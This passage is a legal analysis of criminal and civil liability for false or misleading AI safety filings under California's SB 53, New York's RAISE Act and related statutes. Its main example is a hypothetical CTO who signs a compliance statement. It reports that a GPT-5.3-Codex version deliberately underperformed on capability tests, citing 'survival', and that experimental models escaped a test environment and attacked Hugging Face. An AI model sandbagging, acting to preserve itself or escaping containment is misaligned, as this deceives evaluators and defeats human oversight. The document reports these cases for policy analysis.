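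The truth of sentence (B), "we complied with our framework", depends on what the framework requires. If the framework is ambiguous, the company and its critics can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether (B) is true.

In *United States v. Harra* (2021), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit held that when a reporting rule is ambiguous, prosecutors must prove either that their reading is the only reasonable one or that the statement was also false under the alternative reasonable reading. Wilmington Trust, a Delaware bank, had to tell regulators how many of its loans were past due. It left out some loans that had passed their repayment date, on the ground that the borrowers were still paying interest and the bank was arranging extensions. The court reversed four executives' convictions for false statements.

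The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex raises the same issue. The model was the first that OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. The framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before large-scale internal deployment of models at that level, according to a passage quoted by the technology news site The Decoder. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging the developer's work. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them and had therefore broken SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

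OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It interprets the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model combines High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that indirect tests and its own experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. In the system card, OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that the safeguards applied regardless of autonomy. It promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions.

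The critics seem to have the more natural reading. The framework mentions long-range autonomy when it explains the danger, but the list of required safeguards that follows does not make them conditional on it. Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text did not look ambiguous to him. Still, OpenAI's reading is not absurd, since a safeguard may be unnecessary when the danger it addresses is absent.

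Even on OpenAI's reading, (B) is true only if the model lacked long-range autonomy, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust way to measure this. Its system card contains evidence for both sides. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on hard cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours of work, but the model solved none of the challenges in the security company Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. The evidence on the safeguards is clearer, since OpenAI monitored its internal use of the model only after the fact and conceded that this did not adequately protect against the risks of internal deployment.

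Under the *Harra* rule, a prosecutor would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that OpenAI's reading was unreasonable or that the model had long-range autonomy, and either would be difficult. A civil case under SB 53 would be easier for the state, partly because the standard of proof is lower. It would also help the state that the company wrote the ambiguous text itself, whereas the government wrote the ambiguous rule in *Harra*. Judges often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and they might do the same with a safety framework to keep developers from benefiting from careless drafting.

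OpenAI's concession about the wording supports the argument that (B) was true, but it could also hurt OpenAI, because it is close to an admission that the framework misled readers about how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk. OpenAI could answer that it explained its meaning in the report it published with the model, which is reasonable evidence of good faith.

The state may not need to prove that a statement was false. SB 53 also requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, and the RAISE Act lists failure to comply as a separate violation. If the safeguards were mandatory, their absence would be enough to establish a violation.

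California's attorney general has not announced a case over GPT-5.3-Codex. In February his office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

The Midas Project's second allegation, made in September, is simpler to check. OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework in May. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes it as the document that SB 53 requires. The framework commits OpenAI to assigning each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. The system cards for the next three releases, GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, did not mention the tiers. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance, and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. If OpenAI assigned the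 tiers privately, it may have followed its framework but left required results out of its transparency reports. If it never assigned them, (B) would be false for those models.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. The suit concerns a July incident in which experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances about its monitoring and secure test environments, and broke its own internal policies. Its first page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. No court has yet ruled on whether the assurances were misleading, but a ruling would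 help show how judges read public statements about AI safety.

### Vague frameworks

A framework can be so vague that almost any conduct satisfies it. Gallagher argues that Anthropic has moved toward such a framework. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. By her account, the compliance framework defines tiers of risk but does not commit the company to particular safeguards for each tier. She expects an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it.

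A precise promise is riskier for a company than a vague one because a breach is easier to see. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. The company argued that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. SB 53 was not yet in force, but now that it is, developers have a legal reason to avoid publishing numerical thresholds like this one.

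If the framework is vague, (B) is usually true, but it could still mislead someone who assumes that "we complied" means the company met a demanding standard. It would be hard to prove that the statement was misleading, because the framework is public and readers can see how little it requires.

The state would probably do better to argue that the framework itself is inadequate. New York may find this easier than California, because the New York State Senate's text requires a framework that "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" each subject, whereas SB 53 requires one that "describes how" the developer "approaches" it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) identifies the necessary level of detail as one of the choices California still has to make as it implements the law. SB 53's flexibility is arguably a strength, since, as AI policy analyst Dean Ball has argued, the technology changes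 too quickly for legislators to set the best standards.

### Materiality

To create liability, a false statement usually must also be material. The standard definition comes from *Kungys v. United States* (1988), in which the government tried to revoke a man's citizenship because he had given a false date and place of birth. The Supreme Court held that a statement is material if it has a natural tendency to influence the decision of the body that receives it, or is capable of influencing it, even if the decision doesn't change. In *United States v. Gaudin* (1995), the Court added that in a criminal trial the jury must decide whether a statement was material. The jury must determine what the accused said, what decision the agency was making, and whether the statement could have affected that decision.

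Whether an incorrect figure in a transparency report is material may depend less on the size of the error than on how close the figure is to a threshold. OpenAI classifies cybersecurity risk partly by using CVE-Bench, which measures how consistently a model can exploit flaws in web applications. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and passed OpenAI's threshold. Its predecessor scored 87%, and OpenAI judged it not consistent enough to count as High risk. OpenAI has not published the threshold, but it may lie between these two scores. If so, a three-point error could change a model's classification and the safeguards it needs. An error of the same size in a biology score would probably have been immaterial for GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI was already treating it as High risk in biology.

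Omissions can be material for the same reason. OpenAI ran only 34 of the benchmark's 40 challenges because of technical problems. If it had run the other six, the overall score could have been anywhere from about 77% to 92%. OpenAI disclosed the missing challenges, but a company that did not would give readers too much confidence about which side of the threshold its model was on.

The *Kungys* test is hard to apply to transparency reports, however, because they are addressed to the public. California does not approve models before release, so there may be no government decision for the false figure to influence. The state could argue that the figure might influence the attorney general's decision whether to investigate. A court could also adapt the test from securities law, under which a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, by replacing the investor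 with a reasonable reader of the report. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not define "materially", so either approach is possible.

### Tests that the model may have recognised

A developer can report a test score accurately and still be wrong about what the model can do, because some models behave differently when a task looks like a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions testing its capabilities in subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases, the model's written reasoning mentioned "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

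This does not affect (A), because the tests still ran. A statement such as "the model answered 30% of the questions correctly" would also be true. But if the developer concluded from the low score that the model is incapable of something dangerous, and published the score but left out a finding like Apollo's, the conclusion would be misleading under the reasoning in *Omnicare*, because the omitted finding undermines the basis for the opinion. OpenAI avoided this by publishing Apollo's finding in the system card.

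If nobody had noticed the underperformance, the conclusion would be wrong but could still be reasonable. Reasonableness will probably become a weaker defence as findings like this become more common. A developer that never checks whether its model is holding back may struggle to argue that trusting the score was reasonable.

### Statements that become false later

Courts judge a perjury or false-statement charge by the facts at the time of the statement. Suppose the CTO signs (C) in good faith, and a month later outside researchers find a way around the model's biological safeguards. The risk may now be unreasonable, but her statement was not false when she made it. If instead she signs (A) and a month later discovers the engineer's ticket about the twelfth test, her statement was misleading from the start, although she did not know it.

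Securities lawyers distinguish between a duty to correct a statement that was wrong when the company made it and a duty to update one that became wrong later. US courts have been more willing to recognise the duty to correct. SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, imposes neither duty on safety statements in general. Its closest rule requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version, with reasons, within 30 days. The regular summaries of internal-use risk may also force a company to replace an old claim. But new information about an existing model does not trigger a new transparency report, and amending an incident report is optional.

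The RAISE Act's rules on these documents are nearly the same. A large developer must keep its ownership-and-contacts disclosure up to date, so it must tell New York about a new office address if the change is material. But it has no express duty to revise a published weapons test result that turns out to be wrong.

A later event may also involve a different model from the one a statement described. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines* that the models in the Hugging Face attack had apparently operated independently for days, which the Midas Project's founder took as clear evidence of long-range autonomy. The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, so it does not show that OpenAI's February statement about GPT-5.3-Codex was false. It does mean OpenAI could not safely make the same statement about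 the newer models.

If a company learns of an error in its transparency report and then sends the report to a new customer without a correction, it is arguably making the statement again, this time knowing that it is wrong.

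## Which crimes a false safety filing can be, and what the signer must have known

Lying in a filing under SB 1047 would still have been illegal after legislators removed the bill's perjury clause. Brookings described what remained as "standard civil liability", but California also makes it a felony to knowingly file a false document with a public office. Shouse Law Group, a criminal defence firm, gives the maximum sentence for that felony as three years, compared with four for perjury. If the false-filing law covered SB 1047's statements of compliance, removing the clause shortened the maximum sentence for a lie by only a year.

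### From intent to negligence

Most of these crimes depend on what was in the signer's mind. The Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have drawn on, ranks four states of mind from most to least blameworthy. For a false filing by the CTO, they work like this:

- Intent (the Code calls it "purpose"): she wants the filing to deceive the agency.
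- Knowledge: she is aware that the filing is false, whatever she wants.
- Recklessness: she is aware of a substantial risk that it is false and signs anyway, without a good reason.
- Negligence: she is unaware of the risk, but a reasonable officer would have noticed it.

The crimes below generally require knowledge, and a few also require intent. Negligence is not enough for any of them, although an executive can be convicted under US food and drug law without proof of negligence.

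Several of the statutes also use the word "wilfully", whose meaning varies. In perjury law it roughly means "deliberately". In federal false-statement cases, the Justice Department has accepted since 2014 that the accused must have known her conduct was unlawful, but not necessarily which law it broke.

### Perjury

Under *California Penal Code section 118*, a person commits perjury if she certifies something under penalty of perjury, where state law permits this, and wilfully states as true a material matter that she knows is false. This applies whether she signs inside or outside California. The executive who signs under the state's privacy rules faces this risk, but an officer who sends the state a document under SB 53 does not, unless she or the state's form adds the perjury wording.

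Perjury also has an unusual rule of evidence. The *California Code, Penal Code* bars a conviction if the only proof of falsity is the contradictory testimony of one person other than the defendant. If the engineer testifies that a test never ran and the CTO insists that it did, the engineer's testimony alone is not enough to convict the CTO. Test logs would usually provide the additional proof the prosecution needs.

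Officers sometimes sign statements they neither believe nor disbelieve. Section 125 of California's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement of something the signer does not know to be true as equivalent to a statement she knows to be false. Courts still accept an honest belief as a defence, but if the CTO swore without qualification that the company had complied when she had no idea whether it had, section 125 could satisfy the requirement that she knew the statement was false.

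Federal perjury carries up to five years in prison. The statute, *18 U.S. Code § 1621*, requires that the signer stated something "which he does not believe to be true". A signer with no belief either way also meets this test. The statute covers only declarations that federal law authorises, so a lie on a New York form would not become federal perjury just because the form included the perjury wording.

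### False filings in California

*California Penal Code Section 115* does not require an oath or a signature. The Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, *CALCRIM No. 1945* (2006), lists three elements: the accused offered a false document for filing in a public office or caused someone else to file it, the accused knew it was false, and the office could legally have filed the document if it had been genuine. Each false document is a separate violation, so a company that repeated one lie in four quarterly summaries could face four felony charges.

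The statute uses the word "instrument", which California courts limited for decades mainly to documents such as deeds but have since read more broadly. Richard Powers ran a charter fishing boat and had to send the state monthly reports of his passengers' catch, which prosecutors alleged he had falsified. His lawyers argued that a fishing log was too "mundane" to be an instrument. In *People v. Powers*, Sepulveda (2004) disagreed, because the state required the reports by law and relied on them to set fishing limits. It did not matter that the reports were confidential. The court was deciding only whether the charges could go ahead, not whether Powers had lied.

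The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to review the incident reports that AI developers send it, so a false report would likely fall under section 115. It is a little less certain that the section covers the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. The law requires developers to send them and keeps them confidential, but does not specify what the office should do with them, so a defendant could argue that nobody relies on them.

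Developers only have to publish frameworks and transparency reports on their own websites, and publishing a document is not offering it for filing in a public office. If the CTO knowingly put a false claim about biological weapons in a transparency report, she would violate neither section 115 nor the perjury statute, unless she also sent the report to an agency. Under SB 1047's final text, the officer's signed statement would have gone to the attorney general, and section 115 could have applied to it. SB 53's reliance on publication probably reduced officers' criminal exposure more than the removal of the perjury clause did.

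#### Whether the AI law displaces the felony

Under the Williamson rule, when a specific law covers the same conduct as a general one, California courts often infer that the legislature wanted only the specific law to apply. In *People v. Murphy* (2011), a driver had crashed her car and told a sheriff's deputy that someone had stolen it. She signed the theft report under penalty of perjury, and a jury convicted her under section 115. The California Supreme Court reversed that conviction because a more specific law made false reports of car theft a misdemeanor. It did not decide whether prosecutors could have charged her with perjury, and noted that "instrument" still had no generally accepted definition.

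A developer's lawyers could argue that SB 53's ban on false statements displaces section 115 in the same way, but they would probably lose. Powers made a similar argument about a fishing regulation that penalised inaccurate reports. The appeals court rejected it partly because someone could break the regulation without knowing a report was wrong, whereas section 115 requires knowledge. SB 53's ban does not require knowledge either, and its penalty is civil. SB 53 also makes its duties "cumulative" with those under other laws.

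Legislators who want to be tougher on AI companies could accidentally replace a three-year felony with a lesser crime if they added a misdemeanor for knowingly false AI safety filings. They could avoid this by stating that prosecutors may still use section 115.

### False filings in New York and Illinois

*Offering a false instrument for filing* (Greenberg, 2023) describes two degrees of this offence in New York. The second degree requires that the accused present a written document to a public office, knowing that it contains false information and knowing or believing that it will become part of the office's records. The first degree also requires intent to defraud the state or one of its public bodies. The maximum sentence is one year for the second degree and four years for the first, according to the Blanch Law Firm.

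Intent to defraud does not have to involve money. In *People v. Kase* (1981), New York's highest court upheld a conviction over a false filing with the State Liquor Authority, reasoning that trying to stop the state from doing its job is enough. A CTO who lies in an incident report so that the AI office will not investigate would therefore risk the felony. If she lies only to hide her own mistake from her chief executive, the misdemeanor fits better.

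New York courts have also had to decide when a specific law displaces a general one. A companion part of the treatise, *Offering a false instrument for filing* (2023), reports that a court once barred prosecutors from charging sales tax violations as larceny. The legislature then amended the tax law to preserve charges under the Penal Law, and courts have since routinely upheld false-filing charges over state tax returns. The RAISE Act leaves other laws in place, which should prevent the same dispute.

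A second New York misdemeanor, under the New York Legislature's *Making a punishable false written statement*, is knowingly making a false statement in a document that carries a "legally authorized form notice" that false statements are punishable. The AI office designs the form on which large developers disclose their owners and contacts, so it may be able to add this notice without new legislation. The notice would mostly serve as a warning, since a knowingly false filing is already a misdemeanor of the same class.

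Illinois law appears to offer less. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* preserves duties and remedies under other laws, as California's does. It does not require developers to swear to anything, and perjury in Illinois requires an oath or affirmation. The state does not appear to have a general false-filing offence as direct as section 115, but its forgery statute might cover some false filings. It applies to documents whose contents are materially false, as well as those with a fake signature or date, and carries two to five years in prison. The prosecution must prove intent to defraud. The statute defines this as an intention to make someone create, transfer, alter or end a right, obligation or power, which fits a false deed much better than a false weapons test result.

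### Federal false statements and false records

According to the Justice Department's *Elements of 18 U.S.C. § 1001*, a statement must be material and fall within a federal agency's jurisdiction to count as the main federal false-statement offence, and the accused must have acted knowingly and wilfully. A convicted company can be fined up to $500,000, or twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is more.

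Jurisdiction is the main obstacle to federal prosecution of false AI safety filings. The Justice Department's *Jurisdictional Requirements Satisfied* explains that courts usually look for a matter on which the federal agency has authority to act. Two appeals courts reached different results on false statements made to a state. In *United States v. Wright* (1993), the manager of an Oklahoma water plant had sent the state invented readings of the drinking water's cloudiness. The court upheld his conviction because the federal Environmental Protection Agency, though it had left enforcement to Oklahoma, kept the power to step in. In *United States v. Facchini* (1989), the defendants had lied to Oregon to obtain state-funded unemployment benefits, and the court held that this was not a federal matter.

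SB 53 and the RAISE Act are state laws that no federal agency supervises, so a filing under them looks more like the Oregon case. The likely exception is an incident report made through the RAISE Act's federal option. California and Illinois also allow federal reporting once they have designated a federal scheme. A developer could also violate section 1001 by giving false test results to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation or by including them in a bid for a federal contract.

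The officer does not have to know that the matter is federal. In *United States v. Yermian* (1984), a man gave false answers on a Defense Department security questionnaire. He handed the form to his employer, a private defence contractor, and later said he had not known that it would go to the government. The Supreme Court held by 5 votes to 4 that prosecutors did not have to prove that he knew. Similarly, an AI company that lies to a defence contractor about its safety tests may be lying in a federal matter without realising it.

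A separate law, 18 U.S.C. § 1519, makes it a crime to falsify, conceal or destroy records in order to obstruct or influence a federal investigation or the "proper administration" of a federal matter. Congress passed it in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The maximum sentence is twenty years, four times the usual maximum for a false statement. The law can apply before an investigation has started, and its text does not mention materiality.

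If the Commerce Department asks about the twelfth test and the CTO tells an engineer to change the date in the internal ticket, the CTO could face up to twenty years in prison under section 1519, even if the original filing was an honest mistake. If only New York's attorney general is inquiring, section 1519 generally does not apply, though state laws on tampering with evidence might.

### Lies told to obtain a licence or money

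Federal mail and wire fraud also carry up to twenty years in prison. They apply to schemes that use the mail or an interstate electronic message, whether or not the matter is within a federal agency's jurisdiction, so they could in principle cover a lie emailed to a state office. But the scheme must aim to obtain money or property.

In *Cleveland v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously held that an unissued state licence is not property in the state's hands. Carl Cleveland, a Louisiana lawyer, had helped a client obtain state video poker licences by hiding who really owned the business. Prosecutors argued that the state had a property interest in the licences, partly because it collected substantial fees from them. The Court reasoned that Louisiana's power to choose who could run poker machines was regulatory.

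The same reasoning would probably protect an officer who lied about safety tests to get a state's permission to release a model. California and New York do not license models, but New York and Illinois prohibit large developers from operating a frontier model without a current ownership disclosure. A lie in that disclosure resembles the one in *Cleveland*. If the developer instead lied to reduce the fees it owes the state, the state would lose money and *Cleveland* would not help the developer.

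*Kousisis v. United States* (2025) makes fraud charges easier to bring when someone has paid money. Stamatios Kousisis managed projects for a painting company that won contracts to repair a bridge and a railway station in Philadelphia. The contracts required the company to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. The company claimed to do this but used the business only to pass paperwork along. It did the painting well, and Pennsylvania did not claim the work was defective. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions, holding that a person who uses a material lie to obtain money can commit fraud without intending to cause the victim an economic loss.

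Therefore, if the CTO knows that sentence (B) is false and puts it in a bid to supply a model to a hospital or a state agency, she can't defend herself by showing that the model works well and was worth the price. The lie must still be material to the customer's decision, which would be easy to show if the customer had asked for proof of compliance.

When the deceived agency is federal, prosecutors can get around *Cleveland* by charging conspiracy to defraud the United States, which carries up to five years in prison. The crime includes agreements to obstruct an agency's lawful work by deceit, even if nobody aims to take money or property. It requires at least two people, so it would not cover an officer who acted alone.

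### Wilful blindness

A knowledge requirement gives officers a reason to avoid bad news. The doctrine of wilful blindness reduces this incentive by treating some people who avoid the truth as if they knew it.

The leading definition of willful blindness comes from a patent case, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). A Hong Kong company copied a French firm's deep fryer, using one sold outside the United States that had no US patent markings. It then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him it had copied the design. The Supreme Court held that a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The Court found that the company met both requirements.

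The Court drew the test from criminal law, and federal courts use it in criminal cases. State courts have their own versions, which may be broader or narrower.

The second requirement, deliberate action to avoid learning the truth, protects many busy executives. An officer who suspects that a test was skipped and doesn't ask about it may be reckless, but she may not have taken any such action. If she tells her staff to keep test failures out of her briefings until after the filing, she probably has. Companies often decide in advance what information reaches senior officers, so prosecutors would have to show that the officer shaped that process to avoid learning something she already suspected.

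### What the good-faith exception adds

The good-faith exception in SB 53 and the RAISE Act requires a belief to be reasonable as well as honest. An honest but unreasonable belief is a defence to perjury and to the false-filing offences, but a company that relies on one still violates both AI laws.

New York's ban was originally narrower. According to the National Law Review's summary, an earlier text of the RAISE Act barred developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements in documents under the Act. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It drops "knowingly" and uses the good-faith exception instead.

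The exception is better than a knowledge requirement at making companies look for problems, because a company can be liable for failing to check test results. But "reasonable" is vague, especially for new kinds of tests on which experts disagree. The laws also do not specify who must prove good faith. Courts often place this burden on the party that relies on an exception, which would help the state because the company has most of the evidence.

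The exception does not excuse a breach of the framework. A company that skips a required test and reports it as done, honestly believing that it was, may avoid a penalty for the report but not for skipping the test.

### One signature under each offence

Now suppose the company skipped the twelfth test altogether. Its framework clearly required the test, and the test manager reported the omission in a memo to the CTO a week before the filing. The CTO then signs (B), "we complied with our framework", which is false. Her liability depends mostly on what happened to the memo.

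In the first version, she read it, which is strong but not conclusive evidence that she knew the statement was false. She might have believed that another test satisfied the framework, or that the team had since run the missing test. If she believed neither, she knowingly signed a false statement.

In the second version, she saw the subject line, "Twelfth test not run", and told her assistant to hold the memo until after the filing. She suspected the truth and took a deliberate step to avoid confirming it, which fits *Global-Tech* well. If she had just not got round to opening a memo with a vague title, she would at most have been negligent.

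In the third version, the memo never reached her and nothing else suggested that the company had skipped a test, so she committed none of the crimes.

The table assumes that (B) is material and that the other conditions for each offence are met.

| Law and maximum penalty | Condition besides state of mind | Read the memo | Avoided it | Never received it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California perjury, 4 years | Signed under penalty of perjury | Guilty | Probably guilty | Not guilty |
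| Federal perjury, 5 years | Perjury wording, authorised by federal law | Guilty | Probably guilty | Not guilty |
| Federal false statement, 5 years | Federal matter | Guilty if she knew that lying was unlawful | Probably guilty on the same condition | Not guilty |
| California false filing, 3 years | Offered to a public office | Guilty | Probably guilty | Not guilty |
| New York false filing, second degree, 1 year | Presented to a public office | Guilty | Probably guilty | Not guilty |
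| New York false filing, first degree, 4 years | Presented to a public office | Guilty if she meant to defraud the state | Possible, but intent is harder to prove | Not guilty |
| New York punishable false written statement, 1 year | Form carries the official notice | Guilty | Probably guilty | Not guilty |
| Illinois forgery, 5 years | Document capable of defrauding someone | Guilty only with intent to defraud | Possible, but intent is harder to prove | Not guilty |
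| Federal false records, 20 years | Federal matter | Guilty if she meant to obstruct or influence it | Possible, but intent is harder to prove | Not guilty |
| Mail or wire fraud, 20 years | Scheme to obtain money or property | Guilty if she meant to deceive for gain | Possible, but intent is harder to prove | Not guilty |
| SB 53 or RAISE Act ban, civil fine on a large developer | Company made the statement | Company liable | Company liable | Company liable unless the statement was honest and reasonable |

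In the third version, the test manager's boss may be guilty. If he intercepted the memo so that the CTO would sign, he caused the false filing and knew it was false. California's offence expressly covers people who "procure" a false filing, and federal law punishes a person who wilfully causes an innocent person to commit the prohibited act. The company could be guilty too if the boss acted partly for its benefit.

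The company would also struggle to use the good-faith exception, because it had a written report of the skipped test a week before it filed.

### The Knott amendment

A proposal about trucks and buses shows how Congress could write a broader offence. Knott (2026), in *Amendment Offered by Mr. Knott of North Carolina*, proposed up to five years in prison for certain uses of a "fraudulent certification". The draft defines this as any material statement or omission in connection with a Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration requirement, if the person submitting or using it knows it is "false, fictitious, misleading, or incomplete".

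The last two words matter most, because perjury law does not cover a literally true statement that misleads. Section 1001 covers some half-truths, but for concealment it requires a "trick, scheme, or device". Under a definition like Knott's, sentence (A) could qualify even if literally true, because the CTO would leave out that the twelfth test ran on an older version, though she would still have to know this. The definition also covers a person who uses a certification someone else signed, such as a chief executive who relies on the CTO's statement knowing it is misleading.

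The offence is narrower than the definition. The person must knowingly and wilfully submit or use the certification, and must by that means engage or attempt to engage in unlawful transport between states. An AI version of the offence might apply only if the developer used the certification to release a model unlawfully. That would limit prosecutions to lies with practical consequences, but it would leave out many false reports under laws such as SB 53, which do not make a model's release depend on government approval.

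The word "incomplete" could also cause problems, since every summary of a safety evaluation leaves something out. Requiring the omission to be material would exclude trivial gaps, but officers might still attach thousands of pages to protect themselves. A narrower AI law could punish only omissions that make the rest of the statement misleading.

### Self-incrimination

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from being forced to give evidence against themselves in a criminal case. Safety laws require reports that could expose crimes, so a developer might try to use this protection to avoid filing a report.

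The Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that corporations have no Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination. Under *Braswell v. United States* (1988), an officer must hand over company records even if they would incriminate her, although prosecutors may not tell the jury that she was the one who produced them. If the Commerce Department subpoenas a memo about a skipped test from the CTO's files, the company must supply it, and prosecutors can use its contents against her.

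A statement in the CTO's own words is different, because the privilege protects her personally. If a form requires her to attest to what she knew about the twelfth test, and a truthful answer could help convict her, she has a good argument for refusing to sign. The company must still file. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), a food and drug case, the Court explained that the company has to appoint someone who can answer on its behalf without incriminating himself. Finding such a person could be difficult under rules like California's privacy regulations, which require the signer to have direct responsibility for the work.

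She would have a harder time objecting to the whole reporting system. In the 1960s the Court allowed people to refuse to register as gamblers or members of the Communist Party, because the registration rules targeted groups that the government already suspected of crimes. But in *California v. Byers* (1971) it upheld a law that requires drivers to stop after an accident and give their names, because the law applied to the public at large and driving is legal. Training AI models is also legal, and the frontier AI laws exist mainly to regulate it, so a court would probably uphold their reporting requirements too.

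The privilege does not protect a lie. In *Bryson v. United States* (1969), a union officer falsely denied any affiliation with the Communist Party in an affidavit that federal law required. He argued that the government had no right to demand the affidavit. The Court upheld his conviction under section 1001 without deciding whether he was right, because he could have challenged the requirement instead of lying.

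## Civil liability of the company and its officers

A CTO who never received the memo about the skipped test has committed no crime, but she and her company can still face civil lawsuits. The state can claim penalties. Injured people, government customers and investors can claim compensation. Shareholders can also sue the company's directors and officers on its behalf.

### What the state can collect

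The maximum penalty for a first violation in all three states is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year. That developer earns $1 million in revenue in about 18 hours, and a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue does so in about ten minutes.

These amounts are small compared with the cost of delaying a release. Suppose rerunning the twelfth test would take a week, and the delay would cost the smaller developer a fifth of that week's revenue, or about $1.9 million. That is nearly twice the maximum penalty, which the company pays only if the state finds out and wins.

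Illinois, like New York, sets a $3 million maximum penalty for later violations. If a court counted the same false sentence in six documents as six violations, the total could reach $16 million in either state, compared with $6 million in California. It is unclear whether the higher maximum applies to later violations in the same case or only after a court has already penalised the company once.

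The FRONTIER bill's daily penalty could reach $30 million after 30 days, which is 6% of the smaller developer's annual revenue but only 0.06% of the larger one's. The U.S. House of Representatives text would also let a state attorney general who has opted in to receive developers' reports sue for the federal penalty, although a federal suit over the same violations would take priority.

General consumer law may be a bigger threat. California's unfair competition law, which the state cited when it sued OpenAI in November, allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and one misleading campaign can involve many violations. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a state appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. A court might not count readers of a transparency report in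 the same way, but the state has good reason to argue that it should.

### Whether the officer can be the defendant

The definitions in the AI laws make it difficult for a state to sue the CTO personally. In both the Illinois General Assembly and New York State Senate texts, a "person" can be an individual, but the main penalties apply only to the large frontier developer, which is normally the company. A founder who controls the company counts as its "affiliate", so any revenue of his own counts towards the $500 million threshold, but the penalties do not extend to affiliates. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) does not define "person".

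The registration filings leave slightly more room for argument. Both New York and Illinois can penalise "any person" who submits false information in "its disclosure". New York then counts the days on which "the entity" fails to correct the error, while the Illinois provision says "the person" instead. A CTO who signed the Illinois form could in theory be that person, but "its" suggests that the legislature meant the developer.

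The FRONTIER bill defines a developer as an "entity", so individuals are not liable under it for false statements. However, its emergency orders bind anyone who knows about the order and acts with the developer in the restricted activity. If a CTO knows that the Commerce Department has suspended a model and helps keep it running, she could personally owe up to $10 million a day.

Consumer law also applies to individuals. In *People v. Toomey* (1984), a California appeals court held a company president liable under the unfair competition law because he had taken part in and controlled the company's deceptive sales practices. A CTO who approves a misleading safety page could face a similar claim, even if she signed nothing.

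### People the model injures

Illinois and New York expressly bar private suits over violations of their AI laws. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that California's law, SB 53, has no such bar. Its absence probably makes little difference to injured people, since California courts allow private suits under a statute only if the legislature intended them, and only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalty. A customer who lost money might be able to base an unfair competition claim on an SB 53 violation, but California's unfair competition law gives private plaintiffs only refunds and court orders, not compensation for injuries.

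SB 53 lets safety employees sue if the company retaliates against them. If the engineer reports the twelfth test and then loses his job, he must show that the report probably contributed to his dismissal. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. If he wins, the court can order the company to pay his legal fees.

Everyone else has to rely on ordinary tort law, which all three state laws leave in place. The most likely claim is negligence, which means that the company failed to take reasonable care and this caused the injury. Violating a safety statute can help prove carelessness. In California it can create a presumption of negligence, and in Illinois it is evidence that the jury may weigh. But these rules usually apply only if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of accident that happened, and a company could argue that a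 disclosure law is meant to inform people rather than prevent accidents.

The false filing is probably more useful as evidence. A framework that requires a biological weapons test shows that the company foresaw the danger and considered the test a sensible precaution. If the company reported a test it had not run, a jury may infer that it knew it should have run the test. The plaintiff still has to prove causation, which could be the hardest part. She would need to show that the test would probably have revealed the problem, that the company would have fixed it, and that the fix would have prevented the attack. New York's law also expressly preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else, such as the attacker, was responsible for the harm.

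An officer's involvement can raise the damages. California allows punitive damages, which punish the defendant and are added to the victim's compensation, in cases of malice, oppression or fraud. A company owes them for an employee's misconduct only if an officer, director or managing agent committed, authorised or approved the misconduct, or employed the person knowing they were unfit. The company may therefore avoid punitive damages if only the test manager lied, but this will be much harder if the CTO signed the safety statement knowing it was false.

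#### Misrepresentation that leads to physical harm

A victim can sometimes sue over a false statement even if she never read it. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), school officials had written glowing references for an administrator without mentioning complaints of sexual misconduct against him. A 13-year-old at the school that later hired him alleged that he had molested her. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue the officials' school districts because her school had relied on the letters and the danger to its students was foreseeable.

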